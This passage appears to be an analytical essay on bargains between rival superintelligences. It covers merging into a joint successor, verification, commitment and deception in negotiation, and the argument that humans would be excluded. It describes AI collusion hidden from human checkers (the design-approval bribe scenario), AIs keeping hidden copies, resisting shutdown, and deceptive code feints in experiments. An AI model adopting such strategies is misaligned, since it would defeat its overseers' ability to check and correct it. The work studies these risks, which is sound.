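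A model also might not work towards the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had coherent rankings of outcomes, such as saving lives in particular countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and told them that, if their work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of language models compared the results without knowing which outcome each piece was written for. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

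Adding a plea for more effort produced work that won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models had not been working at their limit. Models also did worse when success would fund something harmful, so the stakes sometimes mattered. But the detailed rankings made no measurable difference on these tasks. A successor that faithfully maximised the fitted utilities might therefore pursue something its parent had never pursued.

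### Checking a new AI and checking an old one

Dai's 2008 message didn't explain why a new AI would be easier to check than an existing one. An existing AI can send its source code to a rival, but the rival can't tell from the code whether the sender's machines are running it. The sender may also have written the code to deceive. With a new AI, both parties choose the design and watch the machines it runs on. They can compare the installed program with the agreed one, character by character, so neither has to trust the other's claims about itself.

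The history of programs that read each other suggests he was right about this. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. His main example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else. This arrangement is fragile, because the program won't cooperate with one that behaves identically but differs by a single character.

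Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that attempts to extend cooperation beyond exact copies had limited success. Programs that cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will do the same have worked only in a special-purpose logical language. In a 2013 tournament where ordinary programs could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

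A jointly built successor avoids the worst of these problems. The AIs can choose a design that is easy to check, and because they have agreed on its exact text, the fragile test for exact copies becomes useful. They still have to work out what the successor will pursue, and if it is a neural network, they could have every number in it and not know. An AI that is much better at design than its partner might also plant a flaw that the partner can't find, so joint construction protects both sides only if they are about equally skilled.

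### Models that read each other's programs

Language models can estimate what a program will do without proving it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how accurate such opinions are. They collected 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all of ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better, but these were short programs that people had written to play a game, not to fool a reader, and a successor AI would be far more complicated.

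The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each copy could read the program its opponent had used in the previous round of matches, and each program received the opponent's current code as input. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Only the last group often wrote feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead whoever read it. Even so, these copies didn't score much more than their opponents.

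The researchers also simulated what would happen if the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers took over. Being able to read an opponent's code therefore doesn't guarantee an honest equilibrium.

Glass replaced code with plain language, writing nine strategies as short documents and matching them in pairs. In each match, a language model applied one strategy, after reading the other side's document, to decide whether to split a sum of money equally or keep it all. A strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, won. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. But when Mirror meets a copy of itself, "both share" and "both take" are equally consistent with its rule, so the model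 has to pick one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that have only partial information about each other. In its experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, though the paper describes a large gap between its toy programs and neural networks.

All these experiments suggest that AIs that can see each other's plans would often cooperate. But the experimenters guaranteed that the program or document shown actually determined the decisions. Rival AIs would have to establish that themselves, so the experiments leave out the hardest part of verification.

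### Handing over control

Even if the two AIs have a design they both trust, they still have to carry out the exchange. In the war example, B gets 42% of the universe from a deal and 32% from fighting. But if B disarms first, A can take the 42% back, so B will foresee this and refuse to disarm. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, because A would benefit from being able to bind itself to the deal but can't.

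A merger is one of the few real ways to keep rival AIs from going back on a deal. Once the merged successor controls everything, the original AIs no longer exist as separate agents that could break the agreement. They can guard against cheating during the handover by transferring control in small steps, as in AI 2027.

Ngo argued that an AI could hide more easily than a person after breaking an agreement, because a person has a body while an AI is code that can copy itself anywhere. A could hand over its factories but secretly keep a copy of itself, and B couldn't rule this out by inspecting the successor. The danger seems smaller if the successor receives nearly all the physical resources, since a hidden copy with no machines to run on can't do much. It would be greater if a small reserve of resources were enough to sabotage the successor or seize it later.

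Some AIs may also be unable to make the promise. Dai pointed out that a corrigible AI, whose overseers can change it or shut it down, seemingly can't merge with one that isn't corrigible in the same way.

### Hidden strength and false goals

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rationally led states ever fight, when war is costly and both sides could do better by agreeing in advance to its likely result. His main answers were commitment problems and private information, meaning that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list both among the causes of conflict between AI systems.

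To illustrate this with the war example, suppose B might have a secret weapon that reverses the odds, giving B rather than A a 60% chance of winning. B expects 0.32 of the universe from a war without the weapon and 0.48 with it. Only B knows whether it has the weapon. For simplicity, assume A makes one offer, and B accepts if the offer is worth at least as much to it as fighting.

If A offers 0.48, B always accepts, and A keeps 0.52. If A offers only 0.32, an unarmed B accepts and A keeps 0.68, but an armed B fights and A expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Let *p* be the probability that B is armed. The low offer is worth 0.68 − 0.36*p* to A, which is more than 0.52 if *p* is below about 44%. So if *p* is 25%, A's best choice is the low offer, which leads to war a quarter of the time even though neither AI has made a mistake. An armed B can't prevent the war just by announcing its weapon, because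 an unarmed B would make the same announcement.

Very capable AIs might solve this by jointly building an inspector that examines B and reports only whether the weapon exists, with A committed to offering more if it does. An armed B would want the inspection, so A could take a refusal as a sign that B is unarmed. But some advantages disappear once the other side learns of them. If B's weapon is a flaw in A's software, even a "yes" would give A reason to look for it. The inspection also works only if A can commit itself before the merger, and the merger was supposed to solve the commitment problem.

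In 2025, Ngo argued that weighted sums aren't incentive-compatible, meaning that parties can also do better by lying about what they want. Suppose that a successor to two AIs, A and B, will choose among three plans by adding up the scores, from 0 to 1, that each AI reports. A's true scores are 1 for a plan that makes mostly paperclips, 0.8 for a mixed plan, and 0.2 for a plan that makes mostly thumbtacks. B's are the reverse. If both are honest, the mixed plan wins with a total of 1.6. But either AI can gain by lying. If A claims to value the mixed plan at only 0.3 and the thumbtack plan at 0, while B stays honest, the paperclip plan wins with 1.2, against 1.1 for the mixed plan and 1 for the thumbtack plan.

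| Who exaggerates | Plan the successor picks | A's true utility | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Mixed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A only | Paperclips | 1 | 0.2 |
| B only | Thumbtacks | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both | Coin toss between paperclips and thumbtacks | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A and B each gain by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but if both exaggerate, both end up with less than if they had been honest. They therefore face a prisoner's dilemma before the successor exists. The Nash solution has the same weakness, because each party can raise its weight by appearing barely interested in a deal.

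Lying would be pointless if the AIs could read each other's goals and strength directly, but that would require examining existing AIs, which Dai's proposal was meant to avoid. Building a successor together lets each side check that the other is keeping the bargain, but it doesn't help them find out what the bargain should be. I think this is the weakest point in the argument for merging, and the point where rival AIs have most reason to prefer something simpler. If they divide territory instead, each can do what it likes with its own part. That removes most of the reason to lie about goals, though they can still bluff about strength.

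### Settling without merging

Hanson doubted that merging would improve coordination as much as Dai expected. He argued that many things affect coordination, and that agents with the same values can still coordinate badly. Dai answered that most of the coordination costs he saw in the real world came from differences in values. Hammond and colleagues give Hanson some support by treating failures among agents with the same goal as a separate problem from conflict, caused by things like incompatible strategies. Two copies of a merged AI at opposite ends of a galaxy would share a goal, but each would be acting on very old information about the other.

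Separate AIs can also cooperate under the right rules. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested six language models on four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. Without added rules, the models made the selfish choice throughout. The researchers then tried repeating the games, showing players each other's records, letting players sign contracts, and letting them delegate their moves to a mediator whose plan everyone could see. Contracts and mediators worked best.

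A contract can make cooperation the better choice without changing either player's goals. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. Suppose, for illustration, that both sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator is closer to a joint successor because it acts for both players, but it follows a fixed plan and the players keep everything they don't delegate.

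In the *CoopEval* games, the software enforced the contracts. Rival AIs would need another enforcer, such as a jointly built AI that polices a treaty or a system of shared law, which might protect humans as well. They would have to check that enforcer too. But the skills that make a merger possible would also make treaties easier, and both parties to a treaty still exist if something goes wrong.

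How much this matters depends on how well the AIs can check the successor. Suppose that policing a treaty would use up 4% of the universe. Splitting the remaining gain equally gives A 56%, compared with 58% from a merger. If the successor has a hidden flaw with probability *q*, and the flaw would leave A with nothing, the merger is worth 0.58 × (1 − *q*) to A. That is more than 0.56 only if *q* is below about 3.4%. War gives A 48%, so A would still prefer a merger to war with a risk of up to about 17%. An AI that is fairly confident in its checks might therefore merge to avoid a war, but it would have to be much more confident to give up a treaty that works.

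## The argument that humans outside the bargain get no weight

The war example has two AIs dividing a universe that also contains humans, and none of the divisions considered so far gives the humans anything. Some writers expect that a real bargain between superintelligences would also give humans nothing. Their argument rests on how bargaining assigns weights and on the claim that humans could do little to change the result. It doesn't assume that the AIs would dislike people.

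### Who counts as a party

Only the parties whose consent the deal requires get weights of their own in the joint utility function. Pareto optimality doesn't protect anyone else, because it only rules out deals that could be made better for one party without being made worse for another party. If one AI wanted paperclips and another wanted thumbtacks, a deal that turned the whole Earth into paperclips and thumbtacks could be Pareto-optimal for them, however bad it was for the people living there.

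A deal needs someone's consent if they could improve it by cooperating or spoil it by resisting. Humans might work for the AIs, or hand over land and power stations without a fight. They might also destroy things the AIs want. Even then, each side would need a way to check that the other will keep its word. If an AI offers humans Australia in exchange for the other continents, and no human can tell whether it will honour the offer, humans have little reason to accept. The AI has a similar problem, because it can't inspect a human government the way it might inspect another program.

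According to the exclusion argument, humans facing superintelligences would have nothing to offer, no way to do serious damage and no means of checking a deal. They would therefore not be parties to the bargain, and their welfare would count only to the extent that some party valued it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a short version of this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Point 34 describes a world with 20 superintelligences that have different utility functions, plus humanity. Yudkowsky thought the obvious equilibrium, the behaviour such a world would settle into, is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". One reason he gave is that humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't join schemes that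 depend on reading it.

Point 35 applies the same idea to plans that set AIs against each other. Suppose people ask an AI that secretly wants paperclips to check the designs of an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design, and the people reading its report would know nothing about the bargain. In a cruder version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, where the checker can see it and humans can't. Humans who built the design would unknowingly build this joint successor, which would then divide the universe between the two AIs.

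Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued the point at more length in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are unsure whether there will be several AIs of similar strength, since one might get far enough ahead to control everything, or several might build a joint successor. But they expect humans to be unsafe even in a lasting society of AIs with property rights, because two AIs can agree on what each of them owns without mentioning humans. Neither gains by recognising human ownership of most of the Earth if humans couldn't put up much resistance.

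Yudkowsky and Soares argue that other AIs might still deal with an AI that robbed humans, because the robbery need not give it a reputation as a thief. Nobody distrusts a farmer for taking eggs from a hen. An AI could consistently respect other AIs' property but not humans', and the other AIs would understand this. They might not need to rely on reputation anyway, if they can inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves to be easy to inspect. Humans couldn't use the same methods, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

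Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice decide by running across a board with options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the power there, although nobody could say in advance when or how. They admit that such predictions are never certain.

These comparisons probably make the case look stronger than it is. Mice and hens can't understand a contract or threaten anyone, and they had no part in creating the farmer. Humans will have built the first of these AIs and will own much of what the AIs run on. The comparisons hold if superintelligences are so far ahead of humans that none of this matters, but whether they will be that far ahead is what is in dispute.

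Yudkowsky and Soares mention that people protect some animals, for example through laws about ecosystems and pets, but only to the extent that fits human values and tastes. In a merger of AIs, humans could have the same kind of protection, limited by the AIs' values and tastes.

### The weight that other parties supply

Suppose that each AI's utility function has two parts, a private goal such as paperclips and some concern for humans:

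*U*ᵢ = (1 − *c*ᵢ)*G*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ*H*

Here *G*ᵢ measures how well AI number *i* achieves its private goal, and *H* measures human welfare, from 0 if everyone dies to 1 if humans do as well as they possibly could. The number *c*ᵢ is the AI's concern for humans, and it is zero for an AI that wants only paperclips. If we put these functions into the joint utility function and collect all the terms that contain *H*, the number multiplying human welfare is

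*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ

The indirect weight on human welfare is the sum, over all parties, of each party's weight multiplied by its concern for humans, *c*. If two AIs have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and only the second has any concern for humans, with *c* = 0.05, the indirect weight is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If only the first AI had that concern, the indirect weight would be 0.03. With 20 equally weighted AIs, one that cares about humans as much as about its private goal (*c* = 0.5) contributes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

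A party that wanted humans to suffer would have a negative *c*, which could cancel another party's concern. In the formula, *H* is what humans themselves would count as doing well. If an AI trained to please people ended up wanting images of smiling faces, that wish would belong in *G* and wouldn't help anyone.

If humans were parties, they would have a weight of their own on top of this sum. The exclusion argument sets that weight at zero, so humans count only through the *c*'s. If those are all zero too, the joint successor doesn't care whether humans live or die. But people occupy land and use energy that could go into paperclips, and an indifferent successor with linear goals would take both whenever they were worth more than the effort of taking them.

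### No power, no weight

We can test the claim that the powerless get nothing by adding humans to the war example and varying what they can do. We assume that each party's utility is its share of the universe, and that humans would get nothing from a war between the AIs.

Suppose that humans have a veto, so that the AIs can't make peace unless humans agree. The disagreement payoffs are then 0.48 for A, 0.32 for B and 0 for humans. The three-way Nash solution is the division with the largest value of

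(*a* − 0.48) × (*b* − 0.32) × *h*

where *a*, *b* and *h* are the three shares. The gains add up to the 0.2 that war would destroy, so their product is largest when each party gains a third of it. Humans get about 6.7% of the universe. They would lose any fight, but they can withhold a peace that is worth 20% of everything.

It's hard to see how humans would get a veto over superintelligences. If the AIs can make peace without them, the three-way Nash product is the wrong tool, because it includes a party whose consent the AIs don't need. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, deals with this case. It treats the parties as joining a coalition one at a time, with each receiving whatever its arrival adds to the amount the coalition can secure. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders.

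In the war example, A alone can secure 0.48 of the universe, B alone can secure 0.32, and together they can secure all of it. If humans can't help either AI or interfere with the deal, they add nothing whatever order the parties join in, so their Shapley value is zero.

Now suppose that the AIs would lose 5% of the universe by leaving humans out. A and B can then secure only 0.95 without humans. Humans add 0.05 if they arrive last and nothing if they arrive earlier. They arrive last in two of the six possible orders, so their Shapley value is 0.05/3, or about 1.7%.

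| What happens if the AIs exclude humans | A's share | B's share | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AIs can't make peace, and fight | 54.7% | 38.7% | 6.7% |
| The AIs lose 5% of the universe | 57.2% | 41.2% | 1.7% |
| The AIs lose nothing | 58% | 42% | 0% |

When humans have a veto, the Shapley value gives them 6.7%, the same as the Nash solution. In each row, humans get a third of what the AIs would lose by excluding them. This fraction shrinks as the number of AIs grows. With Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences, humans join last in one of every 21 possible orders. If humans add something only when they join last, and the AIs would lose 5% by excluding them, humans would get only about 0.24%.

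The claim therefore seems correct in the extreme case, but human shares shrink gradually as human power does. Only the share measures humans' bargaining power, because with linear goals their weight is a third as long as they are a party, whether their share is 6.7% or 1.7%, and falls to zero as soon as the AIs stop needing them.

Shapley offered a fair way to divide gains, but nothing forces the AIs to use it. When excluding humans reduces their gains by 5%, the AIs can still secure 95% without them. They could therefore make humans a final offer of a hundredth of a percent and, even if humans refused, be no worse off than without them. Humans could in turn hold out for nearly 5%. A third of the loss is only a reasonable figure between these limits.

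### What humans could still do

The losses that humans could impose on AIs will change over time. Today, humans own the data centres and power stations that AIs run on, and AIs may need human workers for a long time.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) analyse a conflict between two sides, humans and AIs. In one of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of all resources, so fighting gives each an expected 40% of the original resources.

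If the two sides make peace and split the saving equally, humans get 50%. If their chance of victory later falls to 10%, they expect 8% from fighting, and an equal split of the saving brings their share to 18%. Even if they are certain to lose, they get 10% as long as the war would destroy a fifth of everything, because the AIs would give up a share to avoid the damage. Humans get nothing only when the AIs can win without losing anything.

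This decline is itself a danger. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that shifts in power make it hard for AIs and humans to strike a bargain that both can trust. In the paper's example, humans who expect their share to fall from 50% to 10% might prefer to fight now for an expected 40%. The AIs would gain by promising them 45% permanently, but humans would have to believe a promise that the AIs will later be strong enough to break. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human power. He accepts that models of this kind don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows.

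Humans could also use their early advantage to decide what the AIs value. If this worked, it would last longer than a promise, but it would make the AIs care more about humans without making humans a party to the bargain.

#### Making exclusion expensive

Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could deter an attack by preparing to destroy things that AIs need. They compare this to "dead hand" systems, which were meant to launch nuclear weapons even after a country's leaders had died. A human version might cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips. That would hurt AIs badly but leave most ordinary computing unaffected, since it uses simpler hardware. The system wouldn't have to be perfectly reliable, because even a moderate chance of heavy losses might be enough to prevent an attack.

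The AIs would have a strong reason to disable such a system before negotiating. If they care about what happens across the whole universe over billions of years, losing the Earth's chip factories might set them back by much less than 5%, unless the delay let a rival get ahead. Diffractor's proposal to ignore plans that make sense only as threats would weaken humans further, because a human plan to wreck the chip supply if they were defeated would not count.

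Humans might do better by exploiting rivalry between the AIs. Suppose human support would raise either AI's chance of winning the war by 10 percentage points. If humans back A, its chance rises from 60% to 70%, and the peace deal gives it 66% of the universe. If they back B, each AI has a 50% chance of winning and gets half the universe. A therefore gets an extra 16% of the universe if humans back it rather than B, and B has just as much to gain. Each would bid for human support, so humans could do quite well even though neither AI needs them to make peace.

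Point 35 answers this sort of plan. The AIs together gain nothing from the bidding, since whatever humans receive comes out of their shares. If they can make a binding agreement with each other before either approaches humans, they can keep it all. So the plan works only while the AIs find it harder to deal with each other than with humans.

#### Being worth trading with

Salib and Goldstein put more faith in trade. They want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. Without these rights, they argue, humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI company will want to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI will want to prevent this, so each side does best to strike first. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But a long series of small contracts, such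 as computing power in exchange for a new medicine, could make peace worth more to both sides than winning a conflict.

Because of comparative advantage, trade could continue even if AIs were better than humans at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires an accountant who charges $300, even though she is faster. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might hire humans to maintain its servers, because computing power used to control repair robots couldn't be used to find primes.

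This works only if the AI is short of something that humans don't need. An AI short of chips can give people food and energy in exchange, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would rather take the energy that keeps people alive.

Comparative advantage guarantees that trading with humans is better for the AI than ignoring them, but robbing them might be better still. Suppose a technician's work is worth 10 units a day to the AI, and the land and energy that support the technician would be worth 3. The AI is better off hiring the technician. If it later finds a use for the land and energy worth 12 units, it is better off taking them, even though the work is still worth 10. The AI's gain would also have to exceed what it would lose in a fight, so this protection depends partly on the previous one.

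Salib and Goldstein accept that neither protection would restrain an AI that could attack with trivial losses and gained nothing from trade. If the first AIs to be considered for rights are that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." They propose rights for AIs of moderate power. To keep AIs in that range, they would withhold any right to self-improvement, unsupervised copying or broad privacy, and would attach legal duties to the rights they grant. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it lost all reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to become that powerful, so the two sides differ mostly about how much power that would take and how long AIs might remain moderately powerful.

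In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a different bargain, in which the law would make it a crime to delete an AI and give AIs ownership of the computers they need. She argues that AIs would have reason to take over mainly because humans can switch them off, and that a violent takeover would be a waste of effort if their existence were secure. Salib and Goldstein reject rights of this kind as a route to safety. They argue that a promise not to switch off an AI benefits the AI only by making humans worse off, so the AI has no reason to believe that humans will go on keeping it.

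The exclusion argument adds another difficulty for Sekatskaya. The off switch may provoke AIs, but it is one of the few things that give them a reason to bargain with humans. If humans give it up, they have to rely on something else to deter a takeover.

### Whether AIs would keep a law that covers humans

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Robin Hanson compares humans to pensioners in a foreign country, a position that requires much less of them. Humans could live on their savings without any skills that robots wanted, as long as the robots obeyed a law that covered everyone.

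Hanson explained why robots might keep to it in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a reply to readers who expected robots to exterminate humans. Almost any small group is at the mercy of everyone else. Most people could agree to rob the retired, for instance, but they don't. Organising the robbery would take a lot of effort and make the next one easier to organise, so everyone who took part would have to worry about being the next victim. Groups with many ties to the rest of society are especially hard to attack, since they hear about the plan early and can retaliate or suggest another target. Hanson concluded that humans should integrate robots into society as fully as possible.

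*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a LessWrong post, develops this into a theory of what law does. Everyone promises in advance to side with whoever is under attack, so even a strong attacker faces a stronger group. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority without being caught, and each person they approach has reason to report them. This mechanism doesn't depend on human nature, but human societies also depend on compassion and conformity, and AIs might have less of both. The post suggests looking at groups for whom the public has little sympathy, such as criminals and hated minorities. Its author had the impression, without having studied the question closely, that such people are often treated badly but still much better than they would be without law.

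Fear of setting a precedent could protect humans, and it protects them better when they own less. Suppose humans own 5% of everything, and taking it has a one-in-five chance of starting a war among the AIs that destroys 20%. The expected damage is 4%, so the AIs as a group gain slightly by taking it. If humans own only 1%, the AIs lose by taking it. Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing against a world where humans own most of the Earth's resources, which is harder to defend than Hanson's small pension in a vast economy.

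Dai objects that AIs that have merged can't fight each other, so they needn't fear war or worry about precedents, and would gain from taking even 1%. Hanson later dismissed the premise in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, calling it implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system and so escape the checks that competition provides. The difficulties of verification and hidden information somewhat support his view.

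But AIs can exclude humans without merging. Point 34 requires only that the 20 superintelligences cooperate, and separate AIs could do that by treaty. In 1884 and 1885, European powers that had often fought each other met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, without any African government taking part. AIs could likewise follow strict property law among themselves and exclude humans from it.

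*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* argues that AIs could easily rob humans if there were an obvious line between those the law protects and those it doesn't, because nobody on the protected side would have to fear being robbed next. The post recommends blurring that line with many kinds of robots, mixtures of human and machine, and plenty of trade and friendship between humans and AIs. It warns against separate laws for the two groups.

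The methods by which AIs might come to trust each other would draw a line between them and humans. Suppose that each AI binds itself never to attack any agent that can inspect its code, confirm the promise and make the same promise in a form that others can check. Humans can't meet these conditions, so the rule excludes them all, even though it doesn't mention them or require any ill will towards them. If the other AIs then robbed humans, each AI would still have a clear reason to think itself safe, because it would still meet the conditions.

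Gradual progress might make this less likely. AIs that develop within human institutions would have contracts, debts and customers long before they could replace those institutions. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts to deal with humans and each other, which would give them a stake in the legal system. But Kolt also expects them to help make the law, and AIs that can change the law could narrow the group it protects. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises the broader question of whether the human legal order would remain sovereign over entities that reason and act far beyond human capacities.

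The protection Hanson describes therefore seems real as long as many separate AIs depend on the same courts as humans and would find it difficult or risky to set up new ones. Long habit may make switching harder, but it wouldn't by itself stop AIs from agreeing on new rules once they could do so easily.

### Justice for those who can't bargain

The exclusion argument is a prediction about what AIs would do, not a claim that they would be right to ignore humans. Philosophers have long debated the moral question, because some theories treat justice as a kind of contract, and it's unclear what the parties to such a contract owe people who have nothing to offer.

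In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind to resist mistreatment or make anyone suffer for it. He thought that common humanity would require people to give them "gentle usage", but that the rules of justice and property wouldn't apply. Unrepresented humans would be in the same position relative to superintelligences. The AIs would owe them nothing under the bargain, and their treatment would depend entirely on the AIs' concern for them, the *c*'s in the formula.

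David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) derives moral rules from a bargain among self-interested people, using a rule closely related to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He accepted that those who can't contribute to mutual benefit fall outside such a morality. But he also held that nobody may enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. AIs that followed this restriction couldn't seize the Earth and then negotiate over the rest of the universe. However, Gauthier accepted it because people who hope to cooperate need a fair starting point, and AIs that expect nothing from humans wouldn't share that reason.

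T. M. Scanlon removed bargaining power from the theory. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People count because they can have reasonable objections, even if they can't enforce them. For creatures that can't weigh principles themselves, such as animals, Scanlon considered letting a trustee object on their behalf. Humans can object for themselves, though they might want a trustee if the principles were too complicated for them to follow.

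Scanlon's theory is meant for agents who want to be able to justify their conduct to others. An AI that wants this already has some concern for humans, which would add to their indirect weight. Other AIs would have no reason to listen to a trustee unless the trustee had enough power to be a party to the bargain.

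## Humans represented by an AI that holds their interests

A trustee with enough power to be a party would be a representative AI, an AI party whose own goals include the interests of some or all humans. The other AIs don't need to care about humans. They deal with the representative because they need its consent, and humans benefit because the representative uses what it gains in ways that are good for them.

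Humans' indirect weight in the merged utility function is the AI's weight multiplied by the share of its goals that matches their interests. Suppose the AI's utility function is 0.9*H* + 0.1*E*, where *H* is human welfare and *E* is something its makers instilled by mistake. If the AI's weight is 0.4, human welfare has an indirect weight of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

This product can make a flawed representative look better than it is. Suppose *E* is the number of pictures of smiling faces, and a given amount of matter can produce either one unit of human welfare or 20 units of pictures. Using the matter for people raises the AI's utility by 0.9, while using it for pictures raises it by 0.1 × 20 = 2. An AI with linear goals would therefore make only pictures, and people would get nothing from its 90% accuracy. If the same matter could produce only one unit of pictures, the AI would use all of it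 for people. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we also know how easily the AI can satisfy the mistaken part of its goals.

### Whose interests the AI holds

An AI that shares human values has to combine the interests of different people, so its utility function contains a second weighted sum. A person whom the AI leaves out of that sum gains nothing from the AI's inclusion in a merger. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a committee of officials and technology executives who have to decide what their AI should value. The members ask whether it should balance everyone's interests, whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, and whether each member's views should count equally. They mostly put off answering. Their later AI, Safer-4, tells a rival that it expects to fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies.

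An AI that obeys particular people represents whoever gives the orders. In the same story, the committee has between 10 and 20 members, and its formal orders override everyone else's. The interests of the rest of humanity then count only if the AI serves the committee and the committee cares about other people. If the AI has a weight of 0.4 in the bargain and serves the committee perfectly, but the committee gives outsiders' welfare only a tenth of the weight in its own goals, outsiders get an indirect weight of 0.04.

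Kokotajlo and colleagues think widening the group in control would help, since a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. They also warn that the group could shrink. A chief executive with authority over one generation of AIs could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him alone.

An AI that pursues a flawed proxy for human interests may represent nobody. In the ending of *AI 2027* where humanity dies, the AI breeds human-like creatures that sit in office-like rooms all day, reading about its achievements and approving of them. They are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". Training had left the AI with some drive for approval, which the creatures satisfy with fewer resources than people would need.

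While people can still switch AIs off, every AI has reason to behave well, so it may be hard to tell which ones hold human interests. People might then rely on an AI that doesn't represent them and neglect their other defences.

### One winner or twenty

If AI developers can't be sure of making an AI that holds human interests, many attempts might help. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10% chance of getting everything and a 90% chance of getting nothing. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several AIs would be safer.

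If each of 20 AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that none is aligned is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that humans have at least one representative is therefore about 88%.

Aligned AIs hold a tenth of the weight on average in both cases, even though the chance of having at least one rises from 10% to 88%. A single winner is aligned a tenth of the time and then has all the weight, while aligned AIs in a group of 20 equals usually have one, two or three votes. The group is better for humans if a small weight is enough to keep them alive. It is no better if what humans get rises in proportion to their weight, and it can be worse if a small weight gets them nothing, as it would in a joint successor with linear goals.

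Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that humans might need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs. The size of that critical mass matters a great deal:

| Aligned AIs that humans need, out of 20 | Chance of having that many |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 88% |
| At least 2 | 61% |
| At least 3 | 32% |
| At least 4 | 13% |
| At least 5 | 4% |

If a single AI wins, humans have a 10% chance whatever the threshold. So if they need a quarter of the AIs on their side, they would do better with a single winner. The philosophers add that a minority might still have influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

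### AIs that fail together

The calculation treats the 20 AIs as independent draws, but AIs that learn from similar data by similar methods may well go wrong in the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an example in which a company shuts down a misaligned AI called Agent-4 and replaces it with Safer-1. The new AI reasons in plain English, so people can see what it is planning, but it is still misaligned because its training is largely the same as Agent-4's. The company gets an aligned AI only after it finds a different training method.

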